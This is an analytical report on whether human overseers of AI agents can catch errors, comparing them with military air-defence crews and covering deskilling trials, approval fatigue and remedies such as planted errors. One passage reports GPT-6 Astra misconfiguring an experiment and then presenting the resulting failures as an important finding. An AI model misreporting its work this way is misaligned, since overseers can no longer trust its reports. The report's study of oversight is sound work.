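In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half thought they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. The rest needed supervision, and Anthropic calls it a "paradox of supervision" that supervising Claude takes the coding skills people may lose by relying on it.

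Several engineers explained how the loss might happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documents and code, and learns how the whole system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn the rest of the system. One engineer could instantly recall details about tools they had explored themselves, but had to ask the AI about newer ones. That engineer never formed the skill for the newer tools, whereas others said that skills they already had were fading.

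Their colleagues disagreed about how much it mattered. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another was certain their own skills were fading but thought they could get them back if needed. That may be true for a programmer who can take a month to retrain, but an overseer who notices the loss while an agent is deleting the wrong files has no time to do so. Some engineers occasionally did a task by hand to keep their skills, even though they knew Claude could do it.

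One security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented but inexperienced engineer. Someone with less experience might have admired and approved it. A senior engineer said they could judge Claude's output because they had learned to program "the hard way", and that they would worry more if they were at the start of their career. Bainbridge foresaw this generational problem, and the senior engineer belongs to the first generation.

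But these are people's opinions of their own abilities, which nobody tested. The answers weren't anonymous, the staff had reason to speak well of their employer's product, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The report also cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had speeded them up. People could likewise overestimate or underestimate how much their skills have faded.

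### Learning with AI help

The best evidence on skills that never form comes from a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises. In the trial, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code), some with AI and some without. Everyone then took a test without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in a hundred. They had not finished the task significantly faster.

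The standardised effect was 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer in the AI group did worse than about 77 per cent of the other group. That is a large effect for one session, but with only 52 people the true figure could be considerably smaller or larger. The developers had never used the library before, so the trial shows that they failed to learn a new skill, not that they lost an old one.

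How developers used the AI seemed to affect how much they learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, while those who stayed engaged with the problem kept more of what they might have learned. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign developers to these styles at random, so those who delegated most may have been less interested in the library to begin with.

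Other trials in the review had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 people and found that access to an assistant raised their scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they later worked without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The benefit was concentrated among people who asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in all, help improved people's performance at the time but lowered it afterwards (a standardised effect of about −0.42), mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

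These results are harder to interpret when people choose whether to use AI help. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. The 11 per cent difference might mean that help slowed their learning, or that weaker solvers were more likely to ask for it.

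AI help therefore doesn't always prevent learning. The risk seems to come from having the AI produce the answer, which people who hand tasks to agents do routinely. An overseer might learn a lot by asking an agent to explain each unfamiliar step, but that takes time, and people usually use agents to save time.

None of these trials measured oversight, though a developer who scores badly on a quiz about a library will probably be worse at spotting an agent's misuse of it. The trials also can't show how an expert's skills change over a year, because the longest delay before a later test that the review reports is a week. Measuring that change would require the same before-and-after comparison that radar operators would need, with developers looking for faults in unfamiliar code.

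### How much expertise does an overseer need?

If overseers lose some expertise, the effect on their results depends on how much they started with. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, an AI model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, while users rated from intermediate to expert did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent.

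Most of the benefit comes from getting beyond the novice level. So an expert whose knowledge fades to an intermediate level would lose little on this measure, while a beginner who never reaches that level would lose a lot. That makes the trials on learning more worrying than the engineers' fear of losing their skills.

The expertise that counted was an understanding of the problem rather than the ability to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. An accountant who knows how the books should balance can direct an agent to write the program and notice when the totals are wrong. This counts against a strict version of Vallor's first premise, because the accountant is judging code without having learned to write it.

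But these sessions counted as successful if the user got what they wanted, and a program can do what its user wants while leaving customers' data open to theft. The accountant would notice a wrong total but probably not a security hole. The expertise ratings may also be partly circular, because one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore have made its user look like a novice.

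### Could careless approvals make agents worse?

The final step of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is the most alarming but has the least direct evidence. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. An alert overseer might reject a plan that has a hidden flaw, while a tired one approves it because the summary reads well. If developers count the tired overseer's approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make the next overseer less likely to look closely, and the cycle repeats.

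Evidence supports parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that agree with them more often than another person would. But they don't name a developer that trains its agents on permission clicks, and nobody has measured the whole loop.

The loop also requires careless overseers to favour requests that read well. Suppose an agent writes half of its requests in a smooth style and half in a plain one. If users approve 97 per cent of them overall, the approval rate for smooth requests can be at most 6 percentage points higher (100 per cent against 94). The agent therefore learns very little, good or bad, from overseers who approve almost everything, although a developer with millions of approvals could still detect a small difference. If users approve 61 per cent of plans, the approval rates for the two styles could differ by as much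 as 78 points, so overseers who judge plans by how well they read could do more damage than those who click through every command.

A developer can also break the loop by checking the quality of a sample of approved work and training on the results instead of the approvals. Mitchell and colleagues accept that user feedback can be useful if developers audit approvals against an independent measure. They also note a shift towards training models on feedback from other AI models, which they say weakens human feedback as a corrective. The same shift would weaken the loop, because models would learn less from tired people.

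### Would adaptation, better tools or alignment solve the problem?

The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often as one step in a long plan. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. The tools do differ in this way, but Anthropic's experienced users seem to have adapted, by approving less and interrupting more. It is still unclear whether they interrupt at the right moments.

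The second objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and some of the remedies they propose are tools. But they argue that an explanation helps only someone with the attention and skill to assess it, and that a fluent one can increase trust in a wrong answer. Better displays also can't fix a work schedule that exhausts people.

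Auto mode is a strong example for the other side, since it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. But it does this by taking over the approvals, and it doesn't make the person any better at judging commands. That tradeoff is worthwhile as long as the automated check works and somebody else can tell when it doesn't.

The third objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people intend, won't need vigilant overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Legal requirements mean the job will continue to exist, but they don't show that it does any good. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that no agent could be perfect, because an agent flexible enough to serve many people will face conflicting needs.

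A simpler reply, which also applied to Arkin's robots, is that to establish that the agents are aligned, somebody has to examine their work. That takes the skills that Mitchell and colleagues say people are losing.

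## How far does the military experience carry over to AI agents?

The overseer of an AI agent usually has more time than an air-defence crew and can often undo a mistake. But agents do a far wider range of work than weapons, they change every few weeks, and nobody has to qualify to oversee one. Military experience is therefore fairly useful for explaining why overseers miss errors, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they will.

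### Comparing the two jobs

Gaube and colleagues include autonomous weapons among the fields where researchers have studied human oversight for decades. They argue that today's AI still needs new forms of oversight because it is larger in scale, more complex and more opaque than the systems in those fields. The table compares a Patriot or Aegis crew with a person overseeing a coding agent, the kind of agent for which there is the most evidence.

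| Feature | Air-defence crew | Overseer of an AI agent | Is overseeing the agent easier or harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often seconds to decide | Usually no deadline, but a lot to read | Easier, if people take the time |
| Reversibility | The crew can abort a missile in flight, but not after it hits | The overseer can undo most changes to code, but not a data leak | Easier for most actions |
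| Replay and testing | Live tests are few and expensive | Developers can rerun a task many times on a copy | Easier |
| Feedback on errors | Usually clear after an engagement, but engagements are rare | Fast for faults that tests catch, slow or absent for others | Easier for obvious faults, harder for hidden ones |
| Breadth of tasks | A few kinds of object in the sky | Much of what people do on a computer | Harder |
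| How often the system changes | Major software versions come years apart | New models come weeks apart | Harder |
| Selection and training | The service selects, trains and certifies the crew | Anyone can start without training | Harder for novices, but some experts know more than crews do |
| Gain from approving | No profit, but the crew may die if it wrongly holds fire | The work gets finished sooner | Harder, especially if other people bear the harm |

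### Time, undoing and testing

An agent that asks for permission waits for an answer, as Patriot does in semi-automatic mode, but no missile is approaching in the meantime. Users are short of time because there is so much to read. In Anthropic's data, the average instruction to Claude Code led to 2,400 words of output, which takes about ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who gave 20 instructions a day would need more than three hours just to read the results. Users can decide how much to read, so their time limit is more like the 20 seconds that officers spent on each Lavender target than the few seconds a Patriot crew has.

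Overseers can reasonably check less when mistakes can be undone, but only if somebody notices the damage while a good copy still exists. A backup doesn't help with a leaked password or an email sent to the wrong customer.

Agents are also much easier to study. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person halts or corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. After the 2003 war, the Army had only 11 Patriot engagements to learn from. An army could not stage a thousand encounters with a friendly jet, but Anthropic could show a dangerous command to more than a thousand testers. However, an agent may do the same task differently each time, so a rerun may not reproduce the fault.

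Overseers get better feedback on some errors than on others. A developer learns from a failed test within minutes that the code is wrong, while a security hole may go unnoticed for years. When faults are hidden, the overseer of an agent may get worse feedback than an air-defence crew, because investigators can usually find out what a missile hit.

### A broader machine that keeps changing

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that agents are more flexible and adaptable than traditional automation but often less predictable and harder to interpret. A user might ask an agent to fix a spreadsheet and then change a database, but be competent to judge only the spreadsheet. The Army can write down what a Patriot operator needs to know, but according to Gaube and colleagues, the variety of uses for AI makes it hard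 even to identify the abilities that overseers need.

What overseers learn about an agent's mistakes also goes out of date. A Patriot operator could serve a whole posting with one version of the software, but AI models change more quickly. On 23 October 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of an index that combines many benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Nineteen days later, it reported that the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

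New models usually make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to teach people about. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who used Fable 5.2 before its release, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weak spots were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or hallucinations (made-up facts). The Army could add the 2003 shootdowns to its courses because it could say what had gone wrong.

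### Who oversees, and what they gain

The armed forces certify the people who operate air-defence consoles, while many people who oversee agents have had no training in doing so. But the standard for certification is low, and the Patriot soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years of experience with the system. A programmer who has written code for 15 years brings far more expertise to reviewing an agent's code. That advantage may shrink if the next generation of programmers learns to code with agents from the start.

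A user loses time by refusing an agent's request, while the harm from a bad approval may fall on other people, such as a shop's customers if the agent leaves a security hole in the shop's website. An air-defence crew doesn't profit from firing, although fear for its own ship or battery also pushes it towards approval. But that fear gives the crew a reason to pay attention, whereas a user who wants to go home has a reason to approve requests without checking them carefully.

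### Overseeing a better mathematician

Patriot was brittle, so a skilled operator could sometimes supply judgement that the machine lacked. In some fields, AI agents now outperform their overseers, who may have little to add to the work itself.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Maier pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no paper to read. Alpöge had posted a four-page note and the proof's source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

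The code was 17 million lines long. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to get through it, and probably still wouldn't follow the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release, because it had passed four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
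2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Computers did most of this work, but people had to make sure the statement was right. If Mathlib's version had accidentally covered only some of the function's zeros, a valid proof of it would still have passed the other three checks. So the experts needed to understand the question very well, but they didn't need to be able to answer it. They could also study the statement at length, because it is short and they vetted it before the proof existed.

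Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also had the proof checked. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that Claude Code ran the checks, which included a search of all 175,187 files for hidden assumptions. The verdict came from proof checkers that don't rely on Claude, which addresses the concern that Claude was checking its own proof. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

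Understanding why the proof works is taking longer. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its argument still depended on 13 unproved hypotheses. On 25 November, Anthropic researchers and Claude posted a version of the proof that also passed every check, but it runs to about 76,000 lines and would take about 21 hours to read at a line a second.

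This is a clear exception to Vallor's premise that judging a decision takes experience of making similar ones. But it depends on two conditions that air defence lacks. Mathematicians could state exactly what they wanted and have a computer confirm that they had got it, whereas no program can prove that a radar track is a missile. They could also reject a doubtful proof without doing much harm, but a Patriot crew that rejects a doubtful track may let a real missile through.

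Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the machine fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the pair does better than either would alone. The mathematicians could catch errors without being able to take over. If Claude had stopped near the end, Alpöge might not have been able to finish the proof. That would have been disappointing, but it would be much more serious if an overseer couldn't take over a power grid or a hospital's records.

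### Overseeing a worse colleague

Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. In the same month as the proof, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. An overseer could not have used the index to tell which model's work needed more correction.

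The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they could not have replaced the human graders. The AI evaluator METR found a similar weakness in judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

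An error from Epoch's October round shows the kind of expertise graders still need. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget (the amount of text they could process) so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusions might have believed it. People who have run such experiments themselves are more likely to suspect the set-up, as Vallor would expect.

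The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer, and Epoch's staff were judging whether AI could do their own work, which might have made them strict. But they did drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, so its staff will get less practice at it, though they still do the harder work of designing graphics.

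The proof and the office tasks therefore required different kinds of competence. The mathematicians had to know exactly what they were asking for, while Epoch's graders had to recognise good work. An agent's overseer may need both in one afternoon, and may not realise which kind a task requires.

### How much work does one review cover?

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, the best public models succeeded half the time on METR's largely software tasks when these were about an hour long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported lengths of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

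Suppose an overseer spends half an hour reviewing each finished task. In March 2025, each minute of review would have covered two minutes of skilled work. Now it would cover 54 minutes, and at the same rate of growth it would cover ten times as much in another year. To keep the old ratio, the overseer would have to spend 13.5 hours on each task, which would use up much of the time the agent saved.

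The growth rate is better established than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in the estimates of human working time could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for the leading model at the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so multiplying the task length by the same amount does not always add the same difficulty.

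Everyday work may involve much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, based on METR's measure, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

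Supervising a model that fails half the time is also different from supervising a machine that is rarely wrong. An overseer who gives the model a 27-hour task has every reason to check the result, and will see enough failures to stay suspicious. But most people will probably give agents shorter tasks that usually succeed, and errors will then be rare enough to miss. Knowing how long a task agents can complete 99 per cent of the time would help, but METR doesn't report this because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

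### Is the military the favourable case or the unfavourable one?

The armed forces arguably show oversight at close to its best. Their overseers are disciplined and formally trained, and an inquiry follows when they kill the wrong people. If even these overseers stop questioning a machine, an office worker with a deadline will probably do worse. The aircraft-recognition experiment gives this some support, because West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians did.

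The crews in the best-documented failures were not especially well prepared. The Army had cut Patriot training before 2003, and the Gettysburg had barely sailed with the aircraft it was protecting. Their accidents don't show that well-prepared overseers fail, so they give little reason to expect that an experienced programmer will fail at supervising an AI agent.

The opposite argument is that air defence is close to the worst case. Crews have seconds to decide, cannot undo a shootdown, and may face an enemy who is trying to fool them. Without those pressures, people should do better. For example, officials had more time before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, and they called it off.

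But extra time helps only if people use it. Anthropic's testers weren't under the time pressure of an incoming missile, yet most still failed to refuse a dangerous command. The Israeli officers who used Lavender could choose when to attack, but they hurried anyway. Overseers of agents could do better than air-defence crews, as the unfavourable reading holds, but these cases give reason to doubt its assumption that they will.

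Which reading fits depends on the work. An experienced programmer who reviews changes to their own well-tested program has better conditions than a Patriot crew in most rows of the table. But a novice who has approved a hundred routine requests may then get one that would permanently delete customers' records. The novice can't undo the deletion, may not understand the command, and wants to get on with the work. This situation has few of the advantages of overseeing an agent rather than a weapon, but it still has the disadvantages. Oversight matters most in cases like this, though they may be a small share of all approvals.

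An experiment could show whether training or time does more to help reviewers spot dangerous commands. Researchers would train half the reviewers, then give some people in each half ten seconds per command and the rest as long as they liked. If training made the bigger difference, the military's disciplined training would be an advantage that most overseers of agents lack. If time mattered more, overseers of agents would have the advantage, provided their employers let them take as long as they need.

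### Which findings carry over

Missile batteries and coding agents err at different rates, and their overseers catch different shares of those errors, so rates measured in one setting are a poor guide to the other. We can't estimate what share of an agent's actions will do harm from the Patriot's record of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. The Army likewise couldn't use Anthropic's results to predict how many false tracks its crews will catch.

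Mechanisms carry over better, especially those that appear across different people and machines. Reluctance to report rare targets is one of the best supported, because it appears in many visual search studies. It may partly explain why Anthropic's testers refused less often late in a session. Outdated trust should carry over too. An agent's user may rely on experience with a model the developer has since replaced, much as Gettysburg's watchstanders relied on outdated experience with their faulty IFF. Institutions can also decide how carefully people check, as the Army's 2002 guidance and the Israeli army's approval of Lavender's lists did. A company could do the same by counting finished tasks.

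On the Gettysburg, and apparently before the Minab strike, a warning failed to reach the person who decides. It is less certain that this problem carries over to AI agents. Reid and colleagues expect teams of agents to lose or misread information when passing it to one another, and to reinforce each other's errors. An overseer who sees only the last agent's summary might never learn that another agent had raised a doubt. But Reid and colleagues identified these as possible failures and did not count actual cases.

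Findings about moral engagement apply to only some agents. An overseer approving a change to a website's layout seldom has to consider who may be harmed, so the behaviour of officers who approved air strikes has little relevance. It is more relevant when an agent's action affects people the overseer will never meet, such as patients whose medical records the agent changes.

The armed forces have little evidence on deskilling. They also have little experience of supervising a machine whose reasoning is too difficult for its overseers to follow. Patriot crews could not follow a ballistic missile engagement as it happened because it was over too soon, but experts could reconstruct it afterwards. Specialists had as much time as they wanted to study the Riemann proof, yet they were still working out the argument after computers had confirmed that it was correct.

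## What could keep overseers of AI able to intervene?

An organisation that doubts its overseers can try to make them better at catching errors, or it can arrange the work so that less depends on them. Most proposals take the first approach. Mitchell and colleagues collected more than twenty measures for people who oversee AI agents, from enforced breaks to deliberately planted errors. They explain how each measure should work but do not estimate how much it would help, and they recommend combining several because they doubt any one is enough. The evidence for some measures is fairly good, but others are supported by little more than a plausible argument.

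### Doing some of the work by hand

The most direct remedy for fading skill is to have overseers regularly do the task without AI. Mitchell and colleagues hope this would also prevent the deeper problem of having nobody left in the organisation who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

Practising without an agent adds proportionally more time as agents get faster. Suppose an agent lets a programmer finish tasks in a third of the time, including review. Doing one task in ten by hand would then add 20 per cent to the total. If the agent made the work ten times as fast, it would add 90 per cent. A company competing on speed will therefore be most tempted to drop this practice when its programmers get almost no other practice.

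Choosing tasks carefully makes practice less of a burden. Someone who would have to find a fault in an emergency should practise finding faults, and can leave routine code to the agent. An organisation could also keep a few people in full practice instead of giving everyone a little, which fits Hovd's suggestion that institutions can hold a skill. But an overseer must then be able to reach one of those people in time to prevent harm, which is harder in a missile battery than in an accounts department.

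Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The trials of AI help did not test whether occasionally working without AI preserves an expert's skill over a year. Such practice also makes little sense for overseers who never did the task themselves. An accountant who has an agent write a program would do better to practise checking a set of accounts than to learn to program.

### Planting errors

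Airports test baggage screeners by inserting a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds to the item or misses it, the software reveals that it was fake. An organisation can test the overseer of an AI agent in the same way, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

Planted errors measure how many errors a reviewer catches, which approval rates can't do. They also make errors more common, which in the baggage-search experiments reduced misses but raised false alarms. That tradeoff is worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm means opening a bag and a miss could let a bomb through, but it may not be worthwhile if it leads a reviewer to stop good work all day.

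To see how precise such a test is, suppose a company plants 40 faulty requests among a reviewer's real ones over several months, and the reviewer catches 28. The estimated detection rate d is 28/40, or 70 per cent. With n planted errors, the usual approximate margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / n)

The margin of error here is 14 percentage points, so the reviewer's true rate of catching errors probably lies between 56 and 84 per cent. This is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from someone who approves everything, but not to detect a gradual decline. To show that a fall from 70 to 60 per cent was unlikely to be due to chance, the company would have to plant at least 170 errors before the fall and another 170 after it.

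The company can also estimate how many real errors got through. If the reviewer caught 21 real errors in the same period, and real errors were as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewer probably missed about nine out of 30. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the number missed could be anywhere from 4 to 17, and chance variation in the real errors widens that range.

It takes less time to measure a team's catch rate than one person's. If 100 reviewers each get one planted error and the team catches 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 9 points, although the result doesn't show which reviewers are slipping. Anthropic's test also measured a group, and with 1,053 testers, its figure of 13.6 per cent has a margin of 2 points.

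The estimate is only as good as the planted errors, and an organisation can plant only the kinds it has thought of. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them. Planted errors also have to be harmless. A false track led to the loss of the F-18 in 2003, so an army should plant false tracks only in exercises, not on a live console.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also propose watching for signs such as shorter reviews, fewer refusals or fewer questions when the stakes rise. These signs are easier to collect than results from planted errors but harder to interpret, since a reviewer may speed up because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure.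 For example, a reviewer judged on time spent could leave a review open without reading it.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People tend to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. To prevent this, a reviewer can write down a judgement before seeing the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs with 199 people who received AI advice about food. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that sells AI tools has a reason to leave them out.

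Writing down an answer does not make people stick to it, since participants in the drone experiments answered first and then usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The more dependable benefit is the record, because an organisation that later finds out who was right can see whether a reviewer's reversals corrected mistakes or introduced them.

This measure suits questions with short answers, such as whether a track is a missile. Nobody can write down in advance everything a coding agent should produce, but a developer could list the files it should need to change, then look for changes to any others. That takes a minute, and it would catch an agent that changed the customer database unexpectedly, but not one that wrote bad code in a file on the list.

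### Fewer but weightier approvals

To reduce approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues propose letting the agent do routine tasks freely, showing the overseer related changes together, and requiring explicit approval only before consequential steps.

Software that picks out the riskiest requests could help an overseer stop many more harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of which are harmful, and an overseer spends 30 seconds on each. The review takes 83 hours, and someone who did no better than Anthropic's testers would catch one or two of the ten. If software picked out the 100 riskiest requests, the overseer could spend 50 minutes on each in the same time. If eight of the harmful requests were in that hundred and the overseer caught 70 per cent of them, five or six would never run. The two harmful requests outside the hundred would run without anyone seeing them, so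 the result depends heavily on how well the software identifies risky requests.

Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single requests, which is some evidence that people take weightier decisions more seriously. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the number of approvals will therefore help less than hoped unless the overseer also understands what each approval would allow.

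When people review an agent's changes in a batch, the agent has already made them. That is fine for edits to a document with a saved copy, but a payment or a deletion needs approval beforehand, even though waiting for it slows the agent down. When approval is needed, Mitchell and colleagues would also have the software show the reviewer questions, such as what assumption the approval rests on. A question like that may make reviewers think the first time, but by the fiftieth they may be pasting in the same reply.

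### Rest and rotation

Enforced breaks and shorter shifts can reduce fatigue, but they don't help a reviewer who never knew why a command was dangerous. A break every few hours might also come too late for a task that demands constant attention, since people in the flight-simulator experiment grew less watchful within about 20 minutes.

Each change of shift also creates a risk that the incoming operators won't know what is going on. On the Gettysburg, the operators who had just come on watch reportedly did not know that the system for recognising friendly aircraft was faulty. The plant operators whom Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An organisation that wants its overseers to be both rested and informed has to pay staff for that overlap.

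An organisation should vary people's work during the week but keep them in the same job for years. Mitchell and colleagues want people to rotate between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without, which combines a rest from monitoring with practice. The Army, by contrast, rotates Patriot operators to new posts, which removes them just as they gain experience.

### Separating reviewers from those who gain

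The user of an AI agent gains by approving its work, so Mitchell and colleagues propose giving the review to someone who does not benefit from the result. They would also choose reviewers with the expertise to judge the work and stop rewarding them for how much they approve.

An independent reviewer has to spend time learning what the user already knows about the work. That is worth the time when an agent changes a bank's payment system, but a person building a hobby website has nobody to ask. A second reviewer also adds less than they would if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. In that case, two people who each catch 70 per cent of errors would together catch 91 per cent, but in practice both are likely to miss an error that is well hidden.

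Independence can also make a reviewer refuse too often. If managers blame a reviewer for every harmful approval but never for needless refusals, the reviewer's safest choice is to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. In air defence, that habit would let missiles through. Managers need to count both kinds of mistake, for example by testing reviewers on a mix of planted errors and correct decisions that look odd.

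Separation, breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits have an advantage over training people to notice their own inattention. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, these measures still work after the overseer's judgement has declined.

### Do the rules require competence or only presence?

Hawley complained that officials thought "a warm body" at the console was enough for "positive human control" of Patriot. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that policy language has a similar gap, because the phrase "in the loop" sets no threshold for how good a person's involvement must be. It also leaves unclear who is in the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. DiNapoli would instead make meaningful human control the standard, and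 establish it at several stages of a system's development and use.

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires certified training and "appropriate levels of human judgment", not just a person's presence. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack has less time to think than people planning a strike on a bridge. But the wording also sets no level of skill below which an operator would break the rule. CSIS notes that the presidential memorandum that ordered an update to the directive in June 2026 also requires a review every year after that.

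Congress has considered writing the principle into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require that people be able to supervise, stop and manually control the systems, and that records be kept of how each system selected its targets. Most of these requirements apply to the weapons rather than to the people supervising them. The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses. A record like this could have preserved the early warnings about Patriot that the Army overlooked after 1991. Testing would be assigned to DOT&E, the office that found Patriot training inadequate, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

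A separate bill comes closer to requiring competence. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would require training that lets operators and commanders understand a system's limitations "in realistic operational conditions", with a review every quarter. It would also require systems to report the quality of their input data in near-real time. Such reports might have shown the Gettysburg's watchstanders that their identification system was failing. Still, the bill requires only that adequate training be available, so an army could comply without ever measuring whether operators catch errors.

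The bill would also make a designated commander, defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This settles whom to blame, but it may not help much at the console, where a junior operator has only a few seconds to notice a mistake.

### Five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a US legal minimum for human involvement. A person would have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

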